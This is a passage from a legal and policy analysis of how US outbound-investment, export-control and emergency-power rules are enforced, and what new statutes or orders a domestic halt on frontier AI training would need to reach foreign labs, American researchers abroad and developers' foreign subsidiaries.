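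AI agents probably make an ordinary engineer's move less valuable, and a move by one of the few people who know what to try next more valuable. The number of chips limits both effects, because agents also need computing power. A Chinese lab that hired a leading American researcher would have to divide its chips between her agents, her experiments and the model it was training.

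## How violations are found and punished

On 7 October 2026, 21 months after the outbound program began, the Treasury announced its first fine under it, $200,000 for an investment worth less than half that much. The investment would have been legal if the American parent company had reported it.

A single fine could mean that nearly everyone obeys the rules, or that officials miss most violations. Investments leave contracts, share registers and bank transfers that investigators can find, but advice to a foreign lab may leave almost no record. This makes the US-person rule harder to enforce than the outbound rules, even against conduct it clearly forbids.

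### How officials learn about a deal

Investors are the Treasury's first source of information, because Part 850 requires them to report notifiable deals themselves. In the program's first 21 months, the Treasury received roughly 100 notifications from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. Several investors usually share a funding round, so when one American reports an investment, the Treasury can also check whether any others in the round should have filed.

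Without knowing how many notifiable deals Americans made, officials cannot tell from the number of notices how many deals went unreported. The Treasury would have about 100 notices if Americans made 110 such deals and reported nearly all of them, or if they made 400 and left most unreported.

Commercial data do not supply the missing number. Tng and George's figures on Chinese AI deals combine foreign investors of all nationalities, leave out chip companies, and do not show how much computing power each company used for training. Two American investors in the same funding round may also each file a notice, so the number of notices may exceed the number of deals.

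The Treasury could roughly estimate compliance by sampling Chinese AI and chip deals from a database, finding the ones with American investors, and checking how many had filed. The estimate would probably be too high, because small private deals are the most likely to be missing from both the database and the Treasury's files.

Officials also search for deals that nobody reported. The Treasury says it has been "closely monitoring" investments that were potentially prohibited or that investors had not reported to it. It does not name its sources, but funding announcements, databases such as PitchBook and Chinese company registries are the obvious places to look. Reporters used registration records to identify many of DeepSeek's new shareholders after its October round, and Treasury analysts can read the same records.

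The department also takes tips by email. A fund that turned down a deal for legal reasons has a motive to report a rival that took it, and a former employee with a grievance has a motive to report their old firm.

Some investors report their own violations. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* stresses prompt and complete self-disclosure and lists the factors officials consider in deciding whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. An investor who discovers that she failed to file a required notice therefore has a reason to come forward before the Treasury finds the deal.

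### Amidi and the $92,478 investment

On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private company also known as Noematrix. The company develops robotics and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world. The fund's American parent was Amidi, LLC, which is also the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a well-known backer of start-ups.

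The fund was a controlled foreign entity, so Amidi had to notify the Treasury of the deal as if Amidi had made it, but it never did. The Treasury found the investment through its regular compliance and market monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that the department imposed the penalty in July 2026 and announced it in October. The fine came about 15 months after the deal, which is quick compared with the arms-service prosecutions described earlier.

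It is impressive that officials found such a small deal, made through a foreign fund, but the case was otherwise fairly easy. Part 850 makes a deal notifiable if the target intends its AI to control robots, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it, so the Treasury probably did not have to establish anything about Noematrix's training runs. The company that owed the notice was also in the United States, where the government could collect payment.

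The $200,000 fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half the 2025 maximum for a deal that small. Other investors cannot tell from the announcement how officials chose that amount. The sum is minor for a large venture firm, though the publicity may not be. A firm that invests in dozens of start-ups through foreign funds now has a good reason to check what each fund has bought.

Amidi broke a reporting rule, so the case does not show how the Treasury would treat someone who made a banned investment. Under the proposed rule, the investment itself would have been illegal, because it was in an AI developer and exceeded the $50,000 floor.

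### Benchmark and Manus

In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks for users. Finding the deal required no tip, as other American venture capitalists criticised it on social media, according to Axios' *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026). By May the Treasury was reportedly looking into it.

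At the time of the deal, Manus had its legal home in the Cayman Islands but was otherwise a Chinese company. Being based in China would have been enough to tie it to a country of concern, but the Treasury would also have had to show that it engaged in a listed activity. The legal difficulty was that Manus had built its agent largely on models other companies had trained, which made it hard to say how much training compute counted as its own.

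Manus then left China. A source told Axios that Benchmark had invested on the understanding that the company's 100 or so employees there would move, and they soon did. Semafor reports that the move to Singapore came in the summer of 2025, almost immediately after the Treasury raised its questions. Fortune (2026) mentions American scrutiny and better access to Nvidia's chips as possible motives. According to the law firm Withers, Manus very likely also transferred its intellectual property to Singapore companies, and it reportedly blocked Chinese users from its website.

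None of this should have changed the answer, because Part 850 applies to the facts at the time of the investment. But Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review once Manus had changed its legal home. The government would have had to punish an American fund for backing a company that had since done roughly what Washington might want a Chinese start-up to do. The Amidi fine was the program's first, so the Treasury had evidently not fined Benchmark by then.

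In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for about $2 billion. Meta promised to close Manus's remaining business in China and said that no Chinese owners would be left. From the American side, this looked like a good outcome because Manus and its engineers would join an American company.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on 27 April the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to unwind it.

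Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution" (American Bazaar, 2026). In July, Singapore's government said China's intervention had not violated local laws, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). By October, Manus had separated from Meta and found new investors.

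The American and Chinese governments both knew about the deals they disliked, but only China stopped one. Chinese officials relied on a broad security review, while the Treasury had to decide whether Manus met definitions that investors can read in advance. Those definitions make the American rules fairer and easier to follow, but they also let a company's lawyers argue that it isn't covered. That is partly why the Treasury now wants to redefine "principal place of business."

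### Fines, prison and forced sales

The maximum civil penalty under Part 850 is the greater of twice the value of the transaction and a fixed sum that the Treasury adjusts for inflation. The fixed sum was $368,136 in the US Treasury's *Notice Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty* and rose to $377,700 for the year to 14 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). The maximum would be $40 million for the $20 million investment in the earlier example of a venture fund and a Shanghai lab.

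Wilful violations carry criminal penalties of up to a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to the regulatory text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The penalties also apply to anyone who attempts or conspires to break the rules or helps someone else do it. The Treasury cannot prosecute, so it refers possible crimes to the Attorney General.

Civil and criminal penalties require different states of mind. In a civil case about a prohibited deal, the Treasury can rely on the investor's having had reason to know the relevant facts. A criminal case requires wilfulness, which is harder to prove because prosecutors generally have to show that the investor knew her conduct was unlawful. Suppose a fund manager skips the usual checks and buys shares in a lab that turns out to be above the compute threshold for a ban. She may owe a large fine, but she is unlikely to go to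 prison unless emails or witnesses show that she knew she was breaking the law.

The government can also cancel a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. JD Supra described the power to "nullify, void or otherwise require divestment" in the 2024 draft of the rules, and the Treasury kept it in the final version. The power covers only prohibited transactions, so the Treasury could not have used it against the Noematrix investment, where the violation was a failure to report.

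Forced divestment hurts the investor more than the lab. If Washington orders an American fund to sell its shares in a Shanghai lab, the fund may get a poor price because buyers will know it has to sell. The lab keeps the money it raised, though it loses the fund's future help and its board member. An order to void the deal would go further by requiring the lab to return the money, but a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore it.

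The threat of a forced sale works best before the deal. An investor who might lose her stake in a successful company three years later has less reason to buy it, even if she thinks a fine is unlikely. But few people will believe the threat if officials rarely find violations, and finding them takes staff.

### Money and staff for enforcement

The US Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* requested $7,528,000 and seven additional posts to run the outbound program. The same initiative included $15,859,000, about twice as much, for work with the G20 and other international engagement.

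The COINS Act then authorised $150 million a year. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out the gap between this figure and the Treasury's request in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*. The request is about 5 percent of the authorised amount, but the Treasury made it before Congress passed the Act, and the $150 million applies only to the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years.

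The request for 2027 is therefore a better indication of the administration's plans. The US Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* requests 21 new posts and $13.2 million in program increases for work on the G7, digital assets, housing finance and several other subjects, but lists no increase for outbound investment. Some of the outbound program's costs may be in the department's regular budget, but the Treasury's entire request for international affairs and economic policy was $92.2 million, well below what Congress authorised for the outbound program alone.

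Spending on the program's computer systems is falling as well. The US Treasury's *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments* puts it at $7.7 million in 2025, $5.0 million in 2026 and $3.8 million in 2027. The drop may only mean that the department has finished building the portal where investors file notices.

For comparison, the 2027 budget includes 138 full-time Treasury posts to support the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews inbound foreign investment. The committee needs more people because it reviews deals one by one and often negotiates conditions with the companies. But seven extra employees are not many for an outbound program that has to find unreported deals, trace ownership through several countries and read Chinese corporate filings.

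Congress tried to make hiring easier in the COINS Act. The president can appoint up to 15 people without the usual competitive procedures, and the Treasury and Commerce departments can also make direct appointments, though they still need money for the salaries.

Lawyers who follow the program still expect tougher enforcement. Ryan Majerus, the former trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the changes would presumably be "more enforcement-minded". A broader ban would help officials by leaving them less to prove in each case, but they would also have many more companies to watch.

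### Penalties for helping a foreign program

The US-person rule carries similar penalties. A wilful violation of the export regulations can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 (as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also deny someone's export privileges, which bars them from most dealings in goods, software and technology under US export jurisdiction. That could badly damage the career of an engineer who works with American technology.

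It is unclear whether BIS has ever penalised anyone under Section 744.6 for helping with chipmaking or AI. Even a complete list of cases would be a poor measure of compliance. Chip companies pulled their American staff out of restricted work within days in October 2022, before BIS could have punished anybody under the new limits. Someone who helps a restricted factory may also ship parts or send controlled designs, and investigators can bring charges over those exports instead. BIS would have no grounds under this rule to penalise most work at Chinese AI labs, because ordinary commercial training is not clearly a listed activity.

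Two sanctions cases from 2026 give a better idea of what it takes to punish someone for providing personal services. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) brought both, and neither involved the US-person rule.

In February an American who had helped manage four Syrian real estate companies agreed to pay $3,777,000. As an executive and board member between 2018 and 2021, the person had signed financial statements, approved expenses and supervised fee collection, according to OFAC (2026). In September a US permanent resident agreed to pay $1,427,230 over ties to Iranian companies. The person had co-founded one of Iran's leading software firms in 1987 and was still advising its managers between 2019 and 2021, according to the sanctions blog post *September 10, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). Iranian dividends had gone into the person's American bank accounts, and the FBI's Los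 Angeles office helped with the investigation.

These settlements show that the government can impose large penalties on individuals for advice and management. But both people had formal or financial ties to the companies, and those ties left signatures or bank records. The Syrian case settled more than four years after the conduct, and the Iranian case more than five.

OFAC had less to prove than BIS would in an AI case. US sanctions on Iran prohibit most services to Iranian companies, so proving that an American advised one establishes most of the violation. Under Section 744.6, BIS must also prove that the work was connected to a listed activity and that the American knew about the connection.

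### Why help is harder to trace than money

Several parties to an investment keep records of it for their own reasons. The company has to know who owns it, the bank has to know where the money went, and the investor needs proof of what she bought. Start-ups also like to announce their backers. Working for a foreign developer leaves fewer traces than investing in one, and advising it informally leaves even fewer.

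| Conduct | Records it usually leaves | What investigators still have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares in a foreign lab | Share register, contract and bank transfer; often a public announcement | What the lab was doing and what the investor knew |
| Taking a full-time job there | Contract, payroll, work permit and tax filings; sometimes published papers | What she worked on, whom it helped and what she knew |
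| Consulting remotely for a fee | Invoices and payments; perhaps a contract | What she advised, whom it helped and what she knew |
| Giving unpaid advice | Perhaps some messages or a calendar entry | That the conversation took place at all, and then everything above |

Senior employees of listed companies are the easiest to find. The Wall Street Journal could identify Americans at Chinese chip companies because the firms disclose their top staff, sometimes with their nationality. Private labs such as DeepSeek don't have to make similar disclosures. Their researchers often put their names on papers, but a published affiliation doesn't show whether someone holds a US passport or a green card.

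Tax filings are of limited use in finding violations. An American who lives in Beijing must still report her salary to the IRS, but US law restricts when the IRS may share a return with other agencies. Her employer's records are in China, where the law forbids companies to give data to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

Remote work removes some of the remaining evidence. A consultant in California who advises a foreign lab by video needs no work permit and crosses no border where officials could question her. Her payments may still pass through an American bank, but a transfer from a foreign technology company looks much like any other consulting fee, so the bank cannot tell whether she worked on a website or a training run.

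If a US person advises a foreign AI lab for free, there may be no payment for investigators to find. The US-person rule does not depend on pay, so unpaid help can still be illegal if the person knowingly assists a listed activity. But researchers often discuss their work with friends, former classmates and old colleagues, and most of these conversations are lawful. To identify an illegal one, investigators need to know what the two people said. A court can order an American company to hand over the messages it stores, but investigators first need enough evidence to justify the request. The lead would usually have to come from someone who knew about the conversation, such as a colleague or employer in the United States, because the lab that received the advice has little reason to report it.

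## What the law would have to add to serve a halt

Suppose a domestic halt begins while Part 850 is still in force, and five things happen on the same day:

- An American venture fund buys private shares and a board seat in a Shanghai lab that is training above 10^25 operations.
- Another American fund makes the same kind of deal with a French-owned lab in Paris.
- A US citizen joins a Beijing lab to train a commercial model, with no sign of military-intelligence use.
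- A Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa leaves a lab in California for one in London.
- An American developer stops a training run in Texas and has its British subsidiary finish it in a British data centre.

| Event | Is it unlawful today? | What would the proposed rule add? | What would need a new order or statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund invests in Shanghai | Yes, above 10^25 operations | A ban at any scale | A ban on buying the lab's shares if it lists them |
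| Fund invests in Paris | No | Nothing | Any limit at all |
| US citizen joins Beijing lab | Probably not | Nothing about the job itself | A ban on helping to train commercial models |
| Chinese citizen moves to London | No | Nothing | An exit rule, or a control on the unpublished methods he takes with him |
| Developer uses British subsidiary | No, unless the halt order covers it | Nothing | A duty on the parent for what its subsidiaries train |

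Current law clearly stops only the Shanghai investment. Losing American money would probably hurt least in that case, because leading Chinese labs can replace it with Chinese money. Congress would have to pass a law to close some of the gaps, but the president or an agency could close others alone, sometimes within days.

### Countries and technologies under the COINS Act

The simplest way for the outbound program to cover the Paris investment would be to make France a country of concern, which only Congress, not the Treasury, can do.

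The Treasury can add technologies only for countries already on the list, so adding "frontier training" would not affect a lab in Paris.

The Act's wider test of Chinese direction or control might cover a few labs outside China because of their shareholders. Covington points out that the Treasury could read "control" as broadly as it does when it reviews foreign investment in the United States. The Act might then cover a French lab if a Chinese shareholder owned 15 percent of it and had a representative on the board. Coverage would depend on who owned the lab, regardless of the size of its models.

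Congress could add France, Britain and Japan to the statute's list of countries, but that would put allies beside Iran and North Korea in a law about foreign adversaries. A separate ban on funding frontier AI training, with an exemption for countries with their own halt, would serve a halt better.

### What the Commerce Department may regulate

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains two powers that matter here. One covers items, meaning goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, whoever holds them. The other covers what US persons do, wherever they are, but Congress lets BIS use it only for activities relating to six subjects:

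- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

AI training is not among them. To stop the American in Beijing, the Commerce Department would have to connect her work to one of the six. That is plausible if her lab sells to the police or the army but much harder if it sells chatbots to shops.

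Congress let BIS issue notices to US persons only about support for the listed weapons and nuclear projects. That provision does not include foreign military, security or intelligence services. A notice about ordinary AI training, in Paris or Beijing, would therefore have to rest on a theory about weapons, most likely that a frontier model could help someone design a biological weapon.

The theory has some basis in the statute's wording, which covers activities that "may support" the development of such weapons. But a general-purpose model may support almost anything, and if that were enough, Congress's list of six subjects would limit very little. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency. The export statute shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its rules, so a court might not rule on the theory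 until BIS tried to punish someone.

Congress has widened the list once, in December 2022. Before then, its last entry covered only foreign military intelligence services. In July 2024 BIS proposed using the wider wording to extend the US-person rule to support for armed forces in general, some of the companies that supply them, more intelligence agencies, and police and other security bodies in certain countries. The proposal had not taken effect two years later, since the eCFR text of August 2026 still has only the older limit on support for military intelligence. Reviving it would help reach a Beijing lab that has government security customers, but it would not cover a purely commercial lab or the Paris lab.

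The power over items may be more useful in a halt. BIS could create a control-list entry for unpublished frontier training methods, and a new one for model weights, without asking Congress. If the entries applied to Britain, the developer would need a licence to send its half-trained model and training recipe to its subsidiary. The Chinese researcher would also need one to tell his London colleagues about his old employer's unpublished methods, because the power covers foreign persons who pass on American technology abroad.

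Neither control would stop the work itself. The researcher could still use his general skill, and the subsidiary could start a new run with methods its British staff already knew.

BIS would also have to fit such a control into a statute that Congress wrote for other purposes. The statute's policy is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to limit other countries' military potential or significantly further US foreign policy. Congress also told BIS to maintain American leadership in science and technology, and to have a process for checking whether a foreign equivalent makes a control useless. A halt deliberately puts that leadership at risk, so officials would probably have to defend the controls as foreign policy, such as support for negotiations on an international limit.

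### Emergency powers

The president can move faster than either agency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the statute lets the president forbid anyone under US jurisdiction from acquiring property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Shares in a French lab are such property, so an emergency order could ban the Paris investment the same day, as well as purchases of a Chinese lab's listed shares.

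An order could cover services too. In 2022 the Treasury used emergency powers to stop Americans from providing accounting, management consulting and quantum computing services to people in Russia. Help with training AI models above a certain size could be another category. If the order explicitly covered employment, it would apply to an American who took a job doing this work in Beijing or in Paris.

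The president would first have to declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A foreign lab that keeps training is a foreign source of danger, although the declaration would be slightly awkward if the government had just halted American labs because frontier AI is dangerous wherever it is built. Courts rarely second-guess a declaration of emergency.

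Congress put several kinds of activity beyond IEEPA's reach, and they matter more for AI than for oil or steel:

- **Information.** The president may not use IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, trade in "information or informational materials", in any format. Publications, films and artworks are typical examples.
- **Personal communication.** Letters, calls and similar messages are exempt if they transfer nothing of value.
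- **Travel.** Transactions ordinarily incident to travel are exempt, so an order could ban the American's work in Beijing but not her flight there.

A published paper counts as informational material, but it is unclear how much of a lab's other work does. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally exclude from that category anything that did not fully exist when the parties made their deal. Under the Treasury's reading, an American could sell a Beijing lab an existing textbook but could not write it a new training manual. Trained weights are a file of numbers that a developer can send anywhere, and a court could plausibly treat them as either information or a working machine.

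In 2020 two federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions would probably regulate users' videos and messages, which IEEPA exempts. A developer whose model answers users' questions could make a similar argument. Using the export statute instead would not avoid the problem, because Congress barred BIS from controlling the export of items that IEEPA exempts.

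The Supreme Court's recent ruling on tariffs limits these powers less than it might seem. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* describes the core of the opinion as a distinction between regulating imports and taxing them, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. A ban on investments or services is ordinary regulation, but a president who wanted to discourage investment in foreign labs by charging a fee on each deal would probably need Congress to authorise it.

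The litigation also showed how long an order of doubtful legality can last. The administration announced its "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025, and the Court ruled on 20 February 2026. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). If judges treated an AI order the same way, it could stay in effect for all of a short halt before they settled whether it was lawful. Judges might be quicker to suspend an order that restricted speech, as they were with TikTok.

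### Speech and teaching

Much of what an experienced researcher gives a foreign lab is explanation, which is speech. The best-known cases on whether the government can restrict technical speech concern encryption, which it once controlled as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, found that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

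Researchers challenging a ban could cite two appeals courts that treated code as speech, though neither court left a final ruling barring the government from licensing it. Their case would be strongest if the ban covered publication. If an American posted a training method online for anyone to read, the government would have great trouble justifying a licence requirement merely because a lab in Beijing might read it.

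The government's best reply is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorist list how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute makes it a crime to give such groups "material support", including expert advice and training in a specific skill. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute restricted the activists' speech based on its content, but upheld the ban by 6 to 3, even though the teaching was about peaceful methods.

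The decision would help the government defend a ban on working for a foreign lab, though how much is debatable. The Court stressed that the activists could still say whatever they liked about the groups independently, and that the statute covered only help given to a listed group, under its direction, or in coordination with it. An AI rule could draw the same line by banning employment and private advice while allowing publication.

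But the Court was also deferring to Congress and the executive on terrorism, in a case involving organisations that had killed many people, which a commercial lab in Paris has not done. The government would need evidence that frontier training is dangerous enough to justify the ban and that American advice makes a real difference. A binding halt at home would help its case, since it could hardly have imposed one without such evidence. But if the halt let American labs keep publishing their methods, officials would have to explain why the same knowledge was dangerous only when shared privately.

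In an older case, Edler Industries, a California company, gave technical help with missile parts to aerospace firms in France, a US ally, after the State Department had refused permission. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit upheld the arms export statute, but only by reading it narrowly to require that the information relate significantly and directly to a listed weapon and that the company know about that use. It ordered a new trial. A ban on all support that "may assist" AI training would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one limited to support for frontier runs that the person knows about.

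### Stopping people from leaving

Americans have a constitutional freedom to travel abroad, but the Supreme Court protects it less strongly than the freedom to travel between states. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was traveling abroad to expose the agency's personnel. It held that the freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security and foreign policy.

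Agee was actively damaging intelligence operations, and the Court treated him as an exceptional danger. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Court had struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organisations regardless of what they meant to do abroad. A rule that took away every frontier researcher's passport would resemble the *Aptheker* law more closely. It would also not stop Americans who are already abroad or hold a second passport. Banning the work itself would be easier to defend than restricting travel, and once the work was a crime, the State Department could refuse a passport to someone with a federal arrest warrant.

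The Chinese researcher's position is different, because a 1952 statute makes it unlawful for foreign citizens to leave the United States except under rules the president may set. In theory, the president could require a frontier researcher on a visa to get permission before flying to London.

The United States tried something like this in 1950, when immigration officials stopped Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, from leaving for China. The government suspected him of communist sympathies and kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. His technical information was older when the government let him leave in 1955, but he still had his ability, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

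An exit ban would also conflict with the 60-day limit that pushes many H-1B workers out of the country after they lose their jobs. Letting people from halted labs stay and work for another employer during the halt would remove that pressure. It would raise no constitutional problem and would probably keep more people in the country than an exit ban.

### American developers' foreign subsidiaries

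The developer's move to Britain would probably do more to defeat a halt than any of the other four events. It keeps the team, the money and the half-trained model together, and British law permits it. It is also the easiest to write a rule against, because the parent company is in the United States. The halt order could forbid American developers to train a frontier model anywhere, directly or through a company they control.

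The outbound rules already make parent companies police some of their subsidiaries' deals, but the rules would need rewriting to serve a halt because they regulate investments connected to a country of concern. According to Pillsbury, the COINS Act also exempts certain transactions within a corporate group.

Sanctions law is a closer model. The Cuba embargo binds foreign companies that Americans own or control. In 2012 Congress extended most of the Iran sanctions to such companies and made their American parents liable for the subsidiaries' violations. These rules work because the parent appoints the subsidiary's managers and has assets the US government can seize.

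A halt statute should not copy the provision of the Iran law that let parent companies avoid the penalty by selling the subsidiary, or ending their business with it, within 180 days. That was reasonable for a company selling pumps to Iran, but an American developer that sold its London lab to foreign investors would leave behind an independent frontier lab that US law could barely reach. The statute would need to forbid such a sale, or at least let the government review it and exclude the weights and chips from it.

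Foreign courts and governments may not cooperate. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the American truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a judge appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and fulfil the contract. A 1980 British statute lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to obey foreign trade measures that harm British interests. The British government might well use it to protect a lab such as Google DeepMind, which employs many people and is regarded in Britain as a national success.

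### Models for a new statute

Congress could start from Part 810, the rules that require permission to assist nuclear programs abroad. An AI version would define the covered activity, perhaps as contributing to a training run above a set scale, and sort countries by whether they had limits of their own. An American working in a country with a comparable halt would only have to report her work, but elsewhere she would need specific permission. For the most dangerous work, such as building systems that improve themselves without supervision, she would need permission in every country.

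Such a rule would cover the jobs in Paris and Beijing, and would not depend on guessing whether a model might one day serve military intelligence. Its weak point is defining which work it covers. Special nuclear material is a physical substance inspectors can measure, but the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The Treasury has just proposed dropping its compute thresholds because they became outdated so quickly. Congress would have to let an agency revise the definition often, and researchers would need a way to find out whether it covered a project.

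Weapons conventions take a simpler approach. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make it a crime for their nationals to develop chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so, anywhere in the world. Under the US law implementing this requirement, a US citizen who helps a foreign chemical weapons program commits a federal crime even if she never returns to the US. The government doesn't have to review license applications or list the countries covered.

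Nearly every country belongs to that convention, so an American chemist barred from such work at home cannot lawfully do it in London. Congress could copy the nationality rule for AI without a treaty, since the Constitution allows it to regulate citizens abroad if it makes clear that the law applies there. The rule would not cover a Chinese researcher in London. Only Britain could bind him there, so the model works best when other governments join.

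### Bills that reach abroad

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* in January 2025. It would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China, American investment in Chinese AI development, and AI research by Americans in China or with certain Chinese institutions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would stop both the Shanghai investment and the Beijing job, so it comes closer than any existing rule to restricting investment and work together. But Hawley wanted the United States to beat China in AI, and his bill would not restrict American investment or work in Paris or London.

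Senator Bernie Sanders took almost the opposite approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate in March. It would bar anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects on local communities. Existing centres could keep training models, so the bill falls short of a domestic halt.

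Its foreign provision is very broad, however. From the day of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws. The American standard would include union jobs at data centres and protection against higher electricity bills. Probably no country would qualify at first, so Britain and Japan would lose their supply along with China. The bill contains no limits on investment or on Americans' work abroad, so it would not restrict any of the five events in the scenario, though the Paris lab would find it harder to spend its new money on chips.

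The bill closest to a halt is the one Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or "circumvent" the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

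Congress would do better to name foreign subsidiaries and Americans working abroad than to rely on the word "circumvention." Moving a training run to a British subsidiary looks like circumvention in the ordinary sense, but American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States. The sponsors' main answer to foreign development is diplomacy. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to pursue agreements together with the State Department.

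Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

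### The months before a rule takes effect

The outbound program took effect nearly 17 months after Executive Order 14105. According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury proposed a rule only in June 2024 and finished it that October. The COINS Act again gives the Treasury well over a year to write rules. Chinese labs' current lag behind American labs is much shorter than that, so if a halt's foreign rules took 17 months to arrive, they would miss the period when American money and knowledge were most useful to those labs.

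If the rules were announced early, investors would hurry to close deals before the deadline, and researchers would have a reason to move abroad while it was still legal. Part 850 generally exempted investments that Americans had completed before it took effect. That was fair to investors, but in a halt the same exemption would encourage last-minute deals. Congress could instead let the government unwind deals made after the day a halt was announced. It could not punish people for work that was legal when they did it, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but it could require them to stop.

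BIS can move much faster. Its 2022 limits on help for Chinese chipmaking took effect five days after it announced them, and an emergency order can apply at once. But moving fast causes confusion. In 2022, companies cut off customers the rule did not cover. The government should probably issue an emergency order with a few narrow bans on the first day, then replace it with a statute. That only works if officials have drafted the order, chosen the definitions and talked to allies before the halt begins, and it is hard to keep such preparations secret from the people they concern.

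### Allies that have not halted

The China rules rest on the claim, which US allies mostly accept, that China may use advanced technology against them. During a halt, the United States would need a different argument to persuade the French government to accept limits on a French lab, because the lab would be breaking no law and the government might believe the lab was training its models safely.

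The United States could answer that it was only applying one standard to its own citizens. If training a frontier model is too dangerous for an American to do in California, it is hardly safer in France. A single standard would also be more consistent than the current rules, which treat identical models in Shanghai and Paris differently. Americans already need permission under US law to help with uranium enrichment in friendly countries, and allies have tolerated that for decades.

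Allied governments have been much less patient when Washington tried to bind companies on their soil. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign firms using American technology. The pipeline was lawful in Europe, and governments there wanted it. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. If Washington tried to stop lawful AI training in London through an American parent company during a halt, it would invite the same response.

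Enforcement against individuals would also depend on the ally. Britain normally extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. An American who trained models in London, legally under British law, could expect to remain there if she was willing to risk her American assets and not go home.

If American money and engineers left the Paris lab and nobody restrained China, the halt could give China the lead and weaken the lab most likely to compete with it. A US government that feared Chinese dominance more than frontier AI itself would therefore prefer to let Americans help the French. If it instead opposed that help because it feared the technology wherever it appeared, it would need to say so openly and show that it was accepting the same limits, including on the unreleased models that American labs already have.

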